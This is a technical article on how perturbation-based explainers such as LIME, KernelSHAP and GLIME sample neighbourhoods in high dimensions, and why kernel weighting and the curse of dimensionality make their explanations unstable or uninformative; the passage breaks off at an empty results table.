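# Sampling in high dimensions for local explanations

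## What does a perturbation-based explanation sample?

A machine-learning model that classifies photographs or scores loan applications usually returns only a number. It may have millions of parameters, so inspecting them rarely shows why a particular applicant scored 0.8. Local explanation methods try to identify which parts of one input, the instance x, account for the model's output f(x), rather than explain the whole model. One large family of these methods changes parts of x, runs the model on the changed copies, and infers from the outputs which parts mattered. These methods need no access to the model's internals, so they apply equally to a neural network, a random forest or a commercial service behind an interface.

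The drawback is that the explanation depends on which changed copies the method happened to try. Each run of the model on a changed copy is a query, and the number of queries, n, is the budget. The features are the d units that the explanation scores, such as words, table columns or image patches. Once d passes a few dozen, there are too many combinations of changes to query them all, so the method queries only a sample.

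### LIME, step by step

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations (LIME), a procedure that many later papers modify.

A perturbation-based explanation begins with a choice of features, which need not be the model's own inputs. A text classifier may run on word embeddings, which are long vectors of numbers that people can't interpret, while LIME scores the presence or absence of each word. For an image, a segmentation algorithm groups the D raw pixels into superpixels, which are patches of similar colour. *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021), a mathematical analysis of the image version, uses roughly 100 superpixels per picture. The choice of features limits what an explanation can express. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a model that labels sepia-toned pictures as retro, which no list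 of superpixels can explain because the tone is everywhere in the picture.

Next, LIME draws n masks. A mask z is a vector of d zeros and ones, where 1 keeps a feature and 0 removes it, so x itself corresponds to the mask of all ones. The image implementation keeps each feature independently with probability p = 1/2, so a typical mask removes about half the features. The 2016 paper describes a slightly different scheme, in which LIME first draws at random how many features to keep and then which ones. By default, LIME draws 1,000 masks for images. Ribeiro and colleagues used 15,000 in their simulated experiments on text.

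A mask is not yet an input. Most models cannot run on a picture with a hole in it, so something has to stand in for each removed feature, and that something is the reference value. For a superpixel it is by default the patch's own mean colour, though some users prefer black or a blurred copy. Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025), in *Which LIME should I trust?*, a survey of LIME variants, list the usual choices elsewhere: a placeholder token or plain deletion for a word, and a fixed value or a random draw for a table column. If r is the vector of reference values, the changed input is

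x ⊙ z + r ⊙ (1 − z),

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The choice of r can distort the result. Garreau and Mardaoui point out that if a superpixel already looks much like its replacement, removing it changes almost nothing, and its score can come out near zero even though the patch matters to the prediction.

The method then queries the model, which takes most of the computing time when the model is large. Ribeiro and colleagues reported under three seconds on a laptop for 5,000 samples from a random forest of 1,000 trees, but around ten minutes to explain one prediction of Google's Inception image network. Hardware has improved since 2016, but the computing time still grows in proportion to n.

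Some of the changed inputs barely resemble x any more, so LIME gives each sample a weight that falls with its distance from x:

π(z) = exp(−D(1, z)² / σ²).

Here D measures the distance between the mask and the all-ones mask (this D is a function, not the pixel count), and σ is the kernel width. With a small width, only samples close to x get much weight. The image code uses cosine distance and a default width of 0.25, in a version of the formula with 2σ² in the denominator. Garreau and Mardaoui observe that the weight then depends only on how many features a mask removes, not on which ones. In high dimensions, this kind of weighting can leave hardly any samples with much weight.

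LIME now fits the surrogate, a simple model that imitates f near x. In the usual case it is linear in the mask,

g(z) = β₀ + β₁z₁ + … + β_d z_d,

and LIME picks the d + 1 coefficients that minimise the weighted sum of squared differences between g and the model's answers, plus a small penalty on large coefficients (ridge regression). Ribeiro and colleagues added a step for the sake of readability. They first selected K features with the lasso, a regression whose penalty pushes most coefficients to exactly zero, and then refitted those K by least squares.

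The last step is to read off the coefficients. The image version highlights the superpixels with the largest positive values, usually five of them. *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations* (2024) describes showing a heatmap over all superpixels instead, and notes that LIME has no rule for how many to display. According to the same paper, only the ratios between coefficients are informative, and their absolute size means little.

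Garreau and Mardaoui also derive what a coefficient measures when the kernel is so wide that all samples count equally and n is large. In that case, βⱼ approaches the model's average output over masks that keep feature j, minus its average output over masks that remove it. Both averages run over inputs that have lost about half of their other features. The score that LIME gives a word in a review therefore partly reflects how the model behaves on versions of that review with many of its words missing.

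### KernelSHAP and the wider family

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced KernelSHAP, which keeps the masks and the linear surrogate, drops the penalty, and replaces the distance weights with (d − 1) / (C(d, |z|) · |z| · (d − |z|)), where |z| is the number of features kept and C(d, |z|) is the number of masks of that size. KernelSHAP estimates the Shapley value from cooperative game theory, which is the change in output when feature j is added to the features already present, averaged over all possible orders of adding the features. The weights are infinite for the full and empty masks, which forces the scores to add up to the difference between f(x) and the output with every feature removed.

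*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes LIME and KernelSHAP as one family of surrogates that are linear in the mask but use different kernels. Its taxonomy sorts attribution methods by five choices: what the absence of a feature means, the reference, the path between reference and input, the distribution of perturbations, and the rule some methods use to pass credit back through a network. The reference and the distribution of perturbations matter most for sampling because together they determine which changed inputs the model receives.

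Sarpong and Commey argue that no attribution method is free of such assumptions. Their example is f(x₁, x₂) = x₁·x₂ at the point (1, 1). For the same model and prediction, the two features share the credit equally when the reference is (0, 0), but the second gets all of it when the reference is (1, 0), because the first feature then has the same value at both points.

### Masks or noise

Another way to change an input is to add a little random noise to every coordinate. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, studied a variant called C-LIME that does this by sampling from a Gaussian centred on x. The standard deviation controls how far the samples fall from x, so C-LIME drops the distance weights. It also drops the penalty, which leaves an ordinary least-squares fit, and it needs no reference values.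 They prove that its expected coefficients equal the model's average gradient over the noisy copies. That average is also the output of SmoothGrad, a method that needs access to gradients.

A coefficient estimated from noise is a slope that measures how fast the output changes as a coordinate shifts slightly, while one estimated from masks compares the output with a feature present and absent. The two can differ greatly, since a model's output may barely change when a pixel's brightness shifts slightly but change a lot when the whole patch is removed.

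Masks and noise also place the samples in different regions. *GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023), which generalises LIME to allow Gaussian, Laplace or uniform noise as well as masks, describes the geometry. Masked samples lie only at the corners of a box that has x at one corner and the reference input at the opposite one. They all fall to one side of x, and few fall near it. On ImageNet photographs, their typical distance from x was about 0.7 times the length of x as a vector. Noisy samples surround x and can be as close to it as the user likes, but noise requires features whose values can change slightly, which rules out features such as whether a word is present in a sentence.

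### A model with twenty features

A small artificial model helps to keep these distinctions apart. The instance x has 20 features, all of them present, and the output for a mask z is

f(z) = 0.1 + 0.4·z₁ + 0.2·z₂ + 0.3·(z₃ OR z₄).

The term (z₃ OR z₄) equals 1 if the mask keeps at least one of features 3 and 4, and 0 if it removes both. The output is f(x) = 1 when all features are present and 0.1 when all are removed. Features 5 to 20 have no effect on the output. For example, f could be a spam filter applied to a twenty-word email in which words 3 and 4 are two spellings of a word that indicates spam. Someone who could read the formula would not need an explanation method, so we assume the user can only submit masks and record the outputs.

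### Three things one may want to learn

The most ambitious goal is to find the model's output for every changed input in the neighbourhood of x. For the twenty-feature model with masks, that is a table of 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 outputs. We could see from the table, for example, that features 3 and 4 can stand in for each other, without assuming anything about the form of f.

LIME estimates much less, only the d + 1 coefficients of a linear surrogate, which is 21 numbers here. No linear function equals this f, because OR is not a sum, but the coefficients of the best-fitting linear function are still well defined for any given choice of masks, reference values and weights. Garreau and Mardaoui prove that, for a bounded model, LIME's coefficients concentrate around a fixed vector as n grows. More queries bring the estimate closer to that vector but don't reduce the mismatch between the vector's linear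 function and the model.

Users often want to know only which k features matter most. In the example, the right answer for k = 4 is the set {1, 2, 3, 4}, and a method could return that set even if its estimated coefficients were badly wrong.

Ribeiro and colleagues ran a test of this last kind. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees on book and DVD reviews so that each classifier used at most ten words for any one review, then checked how many of those words appeared in LIME's ten-word explanation. On average, LIME recovered more than 90% of them for both kinds of classifier and both sets of reviews. This is good evidence that LIME can find the features that matter, at least with 15,000 samples and models that use very few words. It is not evidence that the scores are accurate, because recall is unaffected by wrong coefficients. It is also unaffected by irrelevant words that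 fill spare places in the list.

A claim such as "a thousand queries are enough" is therefore unclear unless we know whether they are enough to cover the whole neighbourhood, estimate the coefficients or identify the top k features.

### Local fidelity and stability

Local fidelity, one of two quality measures that come up throughout the literature, is how closely the surrogate matches the model near x. Tan and colleagues measure it in two ways. The first is R², the share of the variation in the model's outputs that the surrogate reproduces. An R² of 1 is a perfect match, and a value near 0 means the surrogate does no better than a constant. For the second, they draw fresh samples from a neighbourhood of chosen size, compute the surrogate's mean squared error on them, and report 1/(1 + error). Knab and colleagues trace low fidelity to more than one cause. The surrogate may be too simple for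 the model, or the sample may represent the neighbourhood badly, and better sampling can fix only the second problem.

Stability is how much the explanation stays the same when the random seed changes. Tan and colleagues run the method with ten seeds, take the K top-scoring features from each run, and average the Jaccard index over all pairs of runs. The index divides the number of features that appear in both lists by the number that appear in either. Two top-five lists with four features in common score 4/6, or about 0.67. Knab and colleagues use the word more broadly to include small changes in the input or the model, but the narrow sense has the advantage of isolating sampling noise.

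A stable explanation can still be wrong. A procedure that named features 5, 6, 7 and 8 of the twenty-feature model on every run would get a perfect stability score of 1, whether or not the model used those features.

### Two meanings of "sparse"

The literature uses "sparse" to describe both perturbations and explanations. A sparse perturbation is an input that differs from x in few features, such as the mask that removes feature 7 and keeps the other nineteen. A sparse explanation gives non-zero scores to only k of the d features.

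Perturbations can be sparse without the explanation being sparse, and vice versa. When Ribeiro and colleagues ran LIME on reviews, it routinely removed a large share of the words at once and then reported ten scores, so the perturbations were dense but the explanation was sparse. Leave-one-out removes each feature alone and records the change in the output. Its perturbations are as sparse as possible, yet it can return a non-zero score for every feature.

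Ribeiro and colleagues wanted short explanations because no reader can take in hundreds of weights, whereas the reason to change few features at a time is to keep the samples close to x. Limiting the explanation to ten words also does not limit the model, which may well use four hundred.

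## Why can a neighbourhood not be sampled densely in many dimensions?

Knowing the model's output everywhere near x would answer any question about the prediction, and this is realistic with one or two features. Suppose the features are numeric and ten evenly spaced values are enough to trace how the output changes along each one. Two features then need a grid of 100 queries, three need 1,000, and d features need 10^d. With 20 features the grid has 10^20 points, which would take about three million years to evaluate at a million queries per second.

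Even the coarsest useful grid, with two values per axis, becomes too large to sample densely as the number of dimensions grows. Masks form this kind of grid. The spam filter with twenty features has about a million masks. It is possible to try them all, but a budget of 1,000 queries would cover only about 0.1% of them. A photograph cut into 100 superpixels has about 1.3 × 10³⁰ masks, which is too many to try.

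### Where random samples end up

LIME and related methods sample at random rather than on a grid, but random samples do not give a fair picture of what surrounds x. In many dimensions, almost all the volume of a region lies far from its centre, so few of the samples land near x.

The volume of a d-dimensional ball of radius r around x is proportional to r^d, so a uniform sample from the ball falls within r/2 of x with probability 2^−d. In two dimensions this is one sample in four. In 20 dimensions it is about one in a million, and half of all samples lie farther than 0.966r from x.

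Sampling from a cube puts points even farther from x than sampling from a ball. An explainer that shifts each coordinate independently and uniformly by at most r samples from a cube with sides of length 2r. The ball of radius r touches every face of that cube, but at d = 20 its volume is only π¹⁰/10! ≈ 0.026 (in units of r²⁰), compared with 2²⁰ for the cube. The ball fills about 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ of the cube, so only about one sample in 40 million falls within r of x. The rest of the volume is in the corners, which extend to a distance of r√20, or about 4.5r, from x.

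Gaussian noise, which C-LIME and SmoothGrad use, places few samples near x in high dimensions, even though its density is highest at x. The squared distance from x is a sum of d squares, each averaging s², where s is the standard deviation of the noise. The sum averages d·s², so a typical sample is about s√d from x. The spread around that distance stays near 0.7s however large d becomes, so the samples form a thin shell. At d = 20, fewer than three samples in 10,000 come within half the typical distance. A standard ImageNet picture has 150,528 pixel values, and adding noise to all of them produces samples about 388s from x, give or take 0.7s.

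| d | Grid with 10 values per axis | Share of a ball's volume in its inner half | Share of the cube that the ball fills | Typical distance of Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 25% | 79% | 1.4s |
| 5 | 10⁵ | 3% | 16% | 2.2s |
| 20 | 10²⁰ | 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 4.5s |
| 100 | 10¹⁰⁰ | 7.9 × 10⁻³¹ | 1.9 × 10⁻⁷⁰ | 10s |

The user can always choose a smaller s to move the whole shell closer to x, but the samples still lie in a shell. Each coordinate changes by only about 1/√d of the total distance, which is 1/388 for the ImageNet picture.

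Masks behave in much the same way. If each of 100 features is kept with probability 1/2, a mask removes 50 on average, with a standard deviation of 5. About 96% of masks remove between 40 and 60 features, and only about one in 25,000 removes 30 or fewer.

### Why distances become nearly equal

Distances between random samples become more similar, relative to their size, as the number of dimensions d grows. The squared distance between two points is a sum of d terms, one for each coordinate. If the terms are roughly independent, the sum's mean grows in proportion to d but its standard deviation only in proportion to √d, so the ratio of standard deviation to mean shrinks like 1/√d. For uniform points in a cube, this ratio is 118% at d = 1, 26% at d = 20 and 12% at d = 100.

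In the late 1990s Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues, in *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?*, proved a more general version for database searches. Their result concerns the distance between a query point and a random data point, raised to a fixed power and then divided by its mean. If the variance of this ratio goes to zero as the dimension grows, the farthest of a fixed number of points ends up barely farther from the query than the nearest. Independent coordinates satisfy this condition, but independence isn't necessary. In one of their examples, every coordinate correlates with every other and the distances still converge. The condition fails when all the coordinates move together exactly, because the points then lie on a line and the problem is one-dimensional however many columns the data has.

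The ratio between the farthest and nearest distances falls quickly as dimensions are added. In simulations with a million uniform points, Beyer and colleagues found that the farthest point was about ten million times as far away as the nearest in one dimension, but only four times as far in 20. *Lower Bounds on Performance of Metric Tree Indexing Schemes* (2008) gives figures for 10,000 points in a 50-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. The median distance from a random location to its nearest neighbour was 1.97, and the average distance between points was 2.87. Even the nearest of the 10,000 points was typically about two-thirds of the average distance away, too far to count as local.

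One case in the Beyer paper is directly relevant to LIME, because masks with a keep probability of 1/2 are random corners of a cube. For such points, the contrast between near and far is even poorer than for uniform points, and it recovers only when the number of samples approaches 2^d.

Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical stability indices for LIME*, blame this effect for a failure of LIME in credit scoring. They ran LIME on a gradient-boosted tree model with 100 variables. The model predicted well, but LIME gave many variables low and almost equal scores, so the explanation did not separate the relevant variables from the irrelevant ones. This is one example, and it doesn't rule out that the model really did rely a little on each of many variables.

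However, *The Curse Revisited* (2021) argues that distances can still be meaningful when they are nearly equal, and that neighbours can remain the right neighbours even when noise dominates the distances. This is true of masks, since a mask that removes 45 features is closer to x than one that removes 55. But an explainer in high dimensions still lacks samples close to x, even if it ranks the distant ones correctly.

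### How much does smoothness help?

The argument so far does not depend on the model. In practice, a model's output at one point usually gives some information about its output at nearby points, and if the model is smooth, a few samples might replace many.

Stone (1982), in *Optimal Global Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Regression*, worked out how far this can go. Suppose f has q derivatives and the only evidence is n noisy observations at random locations. The best error that any method can guarantee for every such function, known as the minimax rate, then shrinks like

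n^(−q / (2q + d)).

A rough derivation shows where the exponent comes from. To reach an error e, cut the region into cells small enough for a simple polynomial to match f within e in each one. In a cell with sides of length h, the polynomial's error is about h^q, so h has to be about e^(1/q), and the region then contains (1/e)^(d/q) cells. Each cell also needs about (1/e)² observations to average out the noise. The total is

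n ≈ (1/e)^(2 + d/q),

which is Stone's rate turned round. For an error of 0.1, leaving out constant factors, it gives these sample sizes:

| Derivatives (q) | d = 5 | d = 20 | d = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁷ | 10²² | 10¹⁰² |
| 2 | 3 × 10⁴ | 10¹² | 10⁵² |
| 10 | 300 | 10⁴ | 10¹² |

Smoothness affects the number of samples only through the ratio d/q. Each extra derivative allows larger cells, but the cells still have to fill all d dimensions, so the saving is large only when q is comparable to d. A function of 100 features would need about 100 derivatives, all of reasonable size, to bring the count down to 1,000. Common models are much less smooth than that. A neural network built from rectified linear units consists of linear pieces, and its slope jumps where they meet. In a random forest, the output itself jumps.

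Because the table leaves out the constants, it shows how the required number of samples grows, not how many a particular model would need. The increase in samples needed to halve the error is more reliable because the constants cancel. For q = 2, halving the error takes about 23 times as many samples at d = 5 and 4,096 times as many at d = 20. *Factor Augmented Sparse Throughput Deep ReLU Neural Networks for High Dimensional Regression* (2022) notes that if the dimension grows as fast as log n, the guaranteed error does not go to zero. For a million samples, log n is only about 14.

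Stone's setting also differs from an explainer's because most models return the same answer every time for the same input, which leaves no noise to average out. Dropping the (1/e)² observations per cell divides every entry in the table by 100, but that still leaves 10¹⁰ samples for q = 2 and d = 20.

The more important difference is that an explainer chooses where to query. When samples fall at random, restricting attention to a single point does not help, since Stone (1980), in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Estimators*, had already found the same exponent, and *Minimaxity and Efficiency in Exponential Family Regression* (2025) describes that result as one about a function and its derivatives at a fixed point. An explainer can learn f(x) exactly with one query, and if f is smooth it can estimate the slope at x from d more queries placed very close by. Covering a neighbourhood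 of fixed size still takes an enormous number of queries, but not every question about the neighbourhood requires covering it.

Because no method can beat this rate, *On the rate of convergence of an over-parametrized deep neural network regression* (2025) concludes that a faster rate is possible only by assuming some structure in the function. The simplest structure is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature. According to the *Factor Augmented* paper, the rate for such a sum has the same exponent as in a one-dimensional problem, whatever the value of d. The spam filter is such a sum except for its OR term.

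### Boundaries that random noise misses

Some models return only a label, such as "approve" or "reject". For these models, a changed input gives an explainer new information only if it crosses the decision boundary, the surface where the label changes.

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, calculated how often random noise manages this. In their simplest setting, the boundary is flat near x and passes at distance ε, and the samples come uniformly from a ball of radius δ around x, with δ at least as large as ε. The probability that a sample has a different label from x is then at most

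½ · (1 − ε²/δ²)^(d/2),

where d counts the coordinates that the noise changes. For noise on raw pixels, that is the number of pixel values D.

If the ball's radius is twice the distance to the boundary, the bound is 2.8% at d = 20, so a few dozen queries could be enough to find a changed label. At d = 100 it is 2.8 × 10⁻⁷, and an explainer would need at least 3.5 million queries on average. The bound falls because a sample crosses the boundary only if it moves at least ε at right angles to it, while a random step of length δ is spread over d dimensions and typically moves only about δ/√d in that direction.

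This problem is hard to detect from the explainer's output. If all 1,000 samples have the same label as x, the best linear surrogate is a constant, with every coefficient at zero. It fits the samples perfectly, and another seed gives the same result. Yet a change half the size of the noise, in the right direction, would flip the label. Unchanged labels show that the region across the boundary takes up little of the ball's volume, but in high dimensions this is almost no evidence of how close the boundary is to x. An audit that uses the same kind of noise is just as likely to miss the boundary.

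A model that returns a score gives the explainer more information, because the score can change while the label stays the same. The problem comes back if the score is saturated, for example when a classifier outputs 0.9999 all around x.

The exponential fall depends on holding the radius fixed as d grows. If the noise is instead Gaussian with a fixed standard deviation s in each coordinate, the chance of crossing a flat boundary depends only on ε/s. For s = ε/2, it is 2.3% in any number of dimensions. But those samples lie about s√d from x. For the small colour photographs in CIFAR-10, which have 3,072 pixel values, that is 28 times the distance from x to the boundary. In high dimensions, random noise therefore rarely crosses the boundary unless its samples are too far from x to be local.

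Sutton and colleagues also tested trained image classifiers. For each picture, they used a gradient-based attack to find a small change that flipped the label, then tried 2,000 random perturbations of up to 2, 5 or 10 times that size. Among the pictures where the attack worked, they measured the share on which at least one of the random perturbations also flipped the label. On CIFAR-10 test pictures, the median share over pairs of classes was 0.17% at twice the size, 2.6% at five times and 41% at ten times. For two ImageNet networks, which have far more inputs, this median was 2.5% and 1.4% at ten times the size.

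The experiments support the claim that random noise is a poor way to find a nearby boundary, but the results do not fit the formula for a flat boundary. With 3,072 inputs and noise ten times the distance to the boundary, the formula predicts about one success in ten million samples. 2,000 tries should therefore almost never have worked, yet they worked for 41% of the pictures. Either the real boundaries bend towards the pictures or the attack overestimated how far away the boundaries were.

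The paper extends the theorem to boundaries with limited curvature and constructs an exception. If the two classes of data meet with no gap, typical points get closer to the boundary as d grows, and the chance that noise flips a label does not go to zero. Such a classifier would be too fragile to be of much use, so the theorem covers the more ordinary situation.

### Real data have fewer dimensions

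The main objection to this argument is that real inputs don't fill the input space. Almost every random setting of 150,528 pixel values looks like static, and photographs occupy a thin, curved sheet within that space, called a manifold. The number of directions in which one can move while staying on the sheet is the intrinsic dimension of the data, and perhaps the formulas should use this number.

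The intrinsic dimension of photographs is surprisingly small. Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, estimated it from the distances between each picture and its nearest neighbours. These distances grow more slowly from one neighbour to the next when the intrinsic dimension is higher. Depending on how many neighbours they used, they got between 26 and 43 for ImageNet and between 7 and 13 for the handwritten digits of MNIST. They checked the estimator on pictures from an image generator in which they controlled the number of free inputs, and they also trained classifiers on such pictures. The classifiers needed more training pictures when the intrinsic dimension was higher, while enlarging the pictures to more pixels had little effect.

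Theory also supports this for nearest-neighbour regression, which predicts an output by averaging over the closest examples. *k-NN Regression Adapts to Local Intrinsic Dimension* (2011) proves that the method's error shrinks at a rate that depends only on the intrinsic dimension around the point being predicted. *Non-Asymptotic Uniform Rates of Consistency for k-NN Regression* (2017) derives an exponent of the same form as Stone's, with the intrinsic dimension in place of the number of coordinates. Similarly, Beyer and colleagues found that when their points lay on a two-dimensional plane, the contrast between near and far distances stayed at its two-dimensional level even with 100 coordinates.

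The objection is right about learning from data, but all of these results concern samples that come from the data, and an explainer generates its own. Gaussian noise spreads equally in all D directions, without favouring the 43 that lead to other photographs. If we take 43 as the dimension and treat the sheet as flat near x, the noise moves a picture about 6.6s along the sheet and 388s away from it. Pope and colleagues use this effect in one of their experiments, where they add high-dimensional noise to real pictures to raise the dataset's intrinsic dimension.

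Other perturbations also leave the sheet. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) explains that if a few hidden variables generate many features, the features have to satisfy many relations among themselves, and replacing some of them with reference values generally breaks those relations. Visani and colleagues note that LIME for tables draws each column independently, so it can produce a 22-year-old applicant with thirty years of employment.

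The simplicity of the training data does not limit what the model does with samples off the sheet. Sarpong and Commey call its behaviour there extrapolation, because training never included such inputs. The model's output might happen not to depend on most directions off the sheet, in which case far fewer queries would be enough, but the low dimension of the training data does not guarantee this.

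Some methods try to keep their samples realistic. For instance, *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) describes a LIME variant that draws its samples from a generative network. Even if every sample were realistic, the samples would still have to cover 26 to 43 dimensions on ImageNet. By Stone's exponent, estimating a function with two derivatives with an error of 0.1 would then take between 10¹⁵ and 3 × 10²³ samples.

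## What happens when distant samples are weighted down instead?

LIME keeps its original samples and gives the distant ones less weight in the regression. This requires no extra queries, but it cannot add samples near x, and in high dimensions hardly any samples are close to x. A narrow kernel therefore gives nearly all the samples negligible weight, while a kernel wide enough to avoid this weights near and distant samples almost equally.

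### A narrow kernel leaves almost no sample

The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted samples that would be as informative as the weighted ones. The usual formula is (Σw)² / Σw², where w is the weight of a sample. It equals the number of samples if all the weights are equal and 1 if a single sample has all the weight.

For masks, we can work out the effective share of the sample exactly. Suppose that each feature is kept with probability 1/2 and that the kernel uses ordinary Euclidean distance between masks. The squared distance from x is then simply m, the number of removed features, and the weight is exp(−m/σ²). Let q = exp(−1/σ²), so that each removal multiplies the weight by q. The average weight is ((1 + q)/2)^d, because each of the d features contributes a factor of 1 or q with equal probability, and the average squared weight is ((1 + q²)/2)^d. For large n, the effective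 share is the square of the former divided by the latter:

[(1 + q)² / (2(1 + q²))]^d.

The bracket is below 1 for any finite σ, so with a fixed kernel width the share falls exponentially as features are added.

| Kernel width σ | q | Effective share, d = 20 | Effective share, d = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 7.9 × 10⁻³¹ |
| 0.5 | 0.018 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.9 × 10⁻²⁹ |
| 1 | 0.37 | 2.1% | 3.9 × 10⁻⁹ |
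| 2 | 0.78 | 74% | 22% |
| 5 | 0.96 | 99% | 96% |

With σ = 1, a thousand queries to the twenty-feature spam filter are equivalent to about 21 equally weighted queries for fitting the surrogate's 21 coefficients. With σ = 0.25, the effective sample size would be about 1 even if all 1,048,576 masks were submitted, because nearly all the weight would be on the mask that removes nothing.

### The penalty pulls coefficients to zero

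Tan and colleagues trace LIME's instability to weights like these. At d = 20 and σ = 0.25, a mask that removes ten features has a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰, and even a mask that removes one feature has a weight of about 10⁻⁷. A thousand random masks have a 2% chance of including one that removes fewer than two features.

Tiny weights also upset the ridge regression. LIME's penalty is λ times the sum of the squared coefficients, with λ = 1 by default, and it does not shrink along with the weights. Suppose for simplicity that all n samples have the same weight w. If the masks remove a feature half the time, the penalty multiplies its least-squares coefficient by roughly

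nw / (nw + 4λ),

where the 4 comes from the variance of a coin flip, which is 1/4. Feature 1 of the spam filter should get a coefficient of 0.4. With 1,000 samples of weight 1, the factor is 0.996 and the penalty makes no real difference. With weights of 0.001 the coefficient drops to 0.08, and with weights of 10⁻⁶ it drops to 0.0001. A user would then be ranking features by differences that are mostly sampling noise.

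The penalty is the easier problem to fix, because multiplying every weight by a large constant restores the balance. That doesn't change the effective sample size, because the constant cancels out. An experiment by Tan and colleagues suggests that the small effective sample size causes more of the instability. Removing the penalty from LIME made its explanations only slightly more stable, while removing the weights helped much more at σ = 0.25 and 0.5. Tan and colleagues explain that without the penalty, near-zero weights leave the regression with too little information to determine all its coefficients.

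In its documentation, DEEL, whose explanation library includes a version of LIME, advises users to adapt the kernel width to the size of the input. Otherwise all the similarities are close to zero, and the result is poor or not a number (NaN).

### A wide kernel hardly selects

The LIME package follows this advice for tabular data. By default, it uses a kernel width of 0.75√d, Euclidean distance and 5,000 samples. This width keeps the weights from vanishing but also makes them nearly equal.

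Suppose the columns are scaled to a standard deviation of 1 and the samples scatter around x with the same standard deviation. With 100 columns, the samples lie in a thin shell about 10 units from x, and the default width is 7.5. With 2σ² in the kernel's denominator, a sample at the typical distance has a weight of 0.41, and about 95% of samples have weights between 0.32 and 0.53. The effective share is 98%, but the weighting reduces the root-mean-square distance from x only from 10 to 9.9. In two dimensions, the same rule would reduce it from 1.4 to 1.0.

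The package's defaults are less local than this example. By default, it centres the samples on the mean of the training data rather than on x. It also sorts numeric columns into quartiles. The distance then depends only on how many columns fall in a different quartile from x, which makes the weights even more alike.

An image explainer can have the same problem. DIANNA, a Python library that wraps LIME, sets a default kernel width of 25 in *lime_image*. If the user keeps LIME's default cosine distance, no mask is more than 1 unit from x, so every weight is above 0.999 and the kernel has no practical effect.

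An intermediate kernel width can lower the average number of superpixels removed by only one or two standard deviations of the original sample before almost nothing is left to fit. For a picture with 100 superpixels, unweighted masks remove 50 on average, with a standard deviation of 5. A Euclidean kernel with σ ≈ 2.2 lowers the weighted average to 45 and leaves an effective sample size of 37% of the original. Lowering the average to 40 leaves 2%, and lowering it to 30 leaves about four samples in ten million.

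### Drawing samples where the weight is

GLIME, the framework of Tan and colleagues, avoids the waste by including the weights in the sampling distribution. LIME draws masks from a distribution P and multiplies each squared error by the weight π(z). GLIME instead draws masks with probability proportional to π(z)P(z) and weights them all equally.

This does not change what the regression is trying to estimate. Let Z be the average weight under P, and let Q(z) = π(z)P(z)/Z be the new distribution. For any loss function and any penalty R,

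E_P[π · loss] + λR = Z · (E_Q[loss] + (λ/Z)R).

The two sides differ only by the constant factor Z, which does not affect which coefficients minimise the expression.

For the Euclidean kernel on masks, Q is easy to sample from. The weight exp(−m/σ²) is a product with one factor of q per removed feature, so the features remain independent. Each is kept with probability

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−1/σ²)).

This gives p = 0.51 for σ = 5, 0.73 for σ = 1 and 0.98 for σ = 0.5. Tan and colleagues call this version GLIME-Binomial. It amounts to LIME with no weights and a different keep probability, so choosing a kernel width means choosing how many features to remove.

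With a finite sample budget, the proof's equivalence holds only if the penalty changes from λ to λ/Z, which is about a million times larger at d = 20 and σ = 0.25. If GLIME-Binomial keeps λ = 1, its penalty is effectively much weaker than LIME's, and the two methods agree only when n is so large that the penalty no longer matters in either. Part of GLIME's practical advantage at narrow widths therefore comes from a relatively weaker penalty.

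Tan and colleagues also derive how many samples are enough to bring the coefficients within ε of their limit with probability 1 − δ. Leaving out constants, the bounds are:

| Method | Sufficient number of samples |
|---|---|
| LIME, main text | ε⁻² d⁹ 2^(8d) e^(8/σ²) log(4d/δ) |
| LIME, appendix | ε⁻² d⁵ 2^(4d) e^(4/σ²) log(4d/δ) |
| GLIME-Binomial | ε⁻² d⁵ e^(4/σ²) log(4d/δ) |

The main text and the appendix give different exponents for the same theorem, and the proof supports the smaller ones. With those, the bound for LIME is larger than the bound for GLIME-Binomial by a factor of 2^(4d), or about 10²⁴ at d = 20. Tan and colleagues conclude that GLIME-Binomial converges exponentially faster, but comparing these bounds cannot prove that LIME needs more samples. Both are upper bounds, which guarantee that a certain number of samples is enough, but far fewer might do. The exact formula for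 the effective share is better evidence because it shows an exponential loss directly.

The bound for GLIME-Binomial is also large, exceeding 10³⁴ at d = 20 and σ = 0.25, so it cannot explain why the method looked stable after a few hundred samples.

### Stable because nothing changes?

That result comes from an experiment in which Tan and colleagues picked 100 ImageNet classes at random and one picture from each, and explained the predictions of ResNet18, a standard image classifier. At σ = 0.25, LIME's Jaccard index for the top 20 superpixels was only about 0.4 even with more than 2,000 samples. Tan and colleagues describe GLIME-Binomial and GLIME-Gauss, which adds Gaussian noise instead of masking, as stable with 200 to 400 samples. Results were similar for a small Swin Transformer, which has a different architecture.

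An index of 0.4 means that two lists of 20 superpixels have about 11 in common. In a picture with 40 superpixels, that is only slightly more than the 10 that two random lists would share on average.

GLIME-Binomial's high score is also doubtful. At σ = 0.25, its formula gives each feature a 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ probability of being removed. Even with 100 superpixels, only about one mask in 89,000 removes anything, so a run with 400 samples would have less than a 0.5% chance of including even one changed picture. In all other runs, the 400 samples would be identical copies of the original picture. The regression would then have no data to distinguish the superpixels and would give them all the same coefficient. The top 20 would depend on how the code breaks ties, which it would presumably do the same way for every seed.

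The published scores mostly fit this account:

| Method | Samples | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
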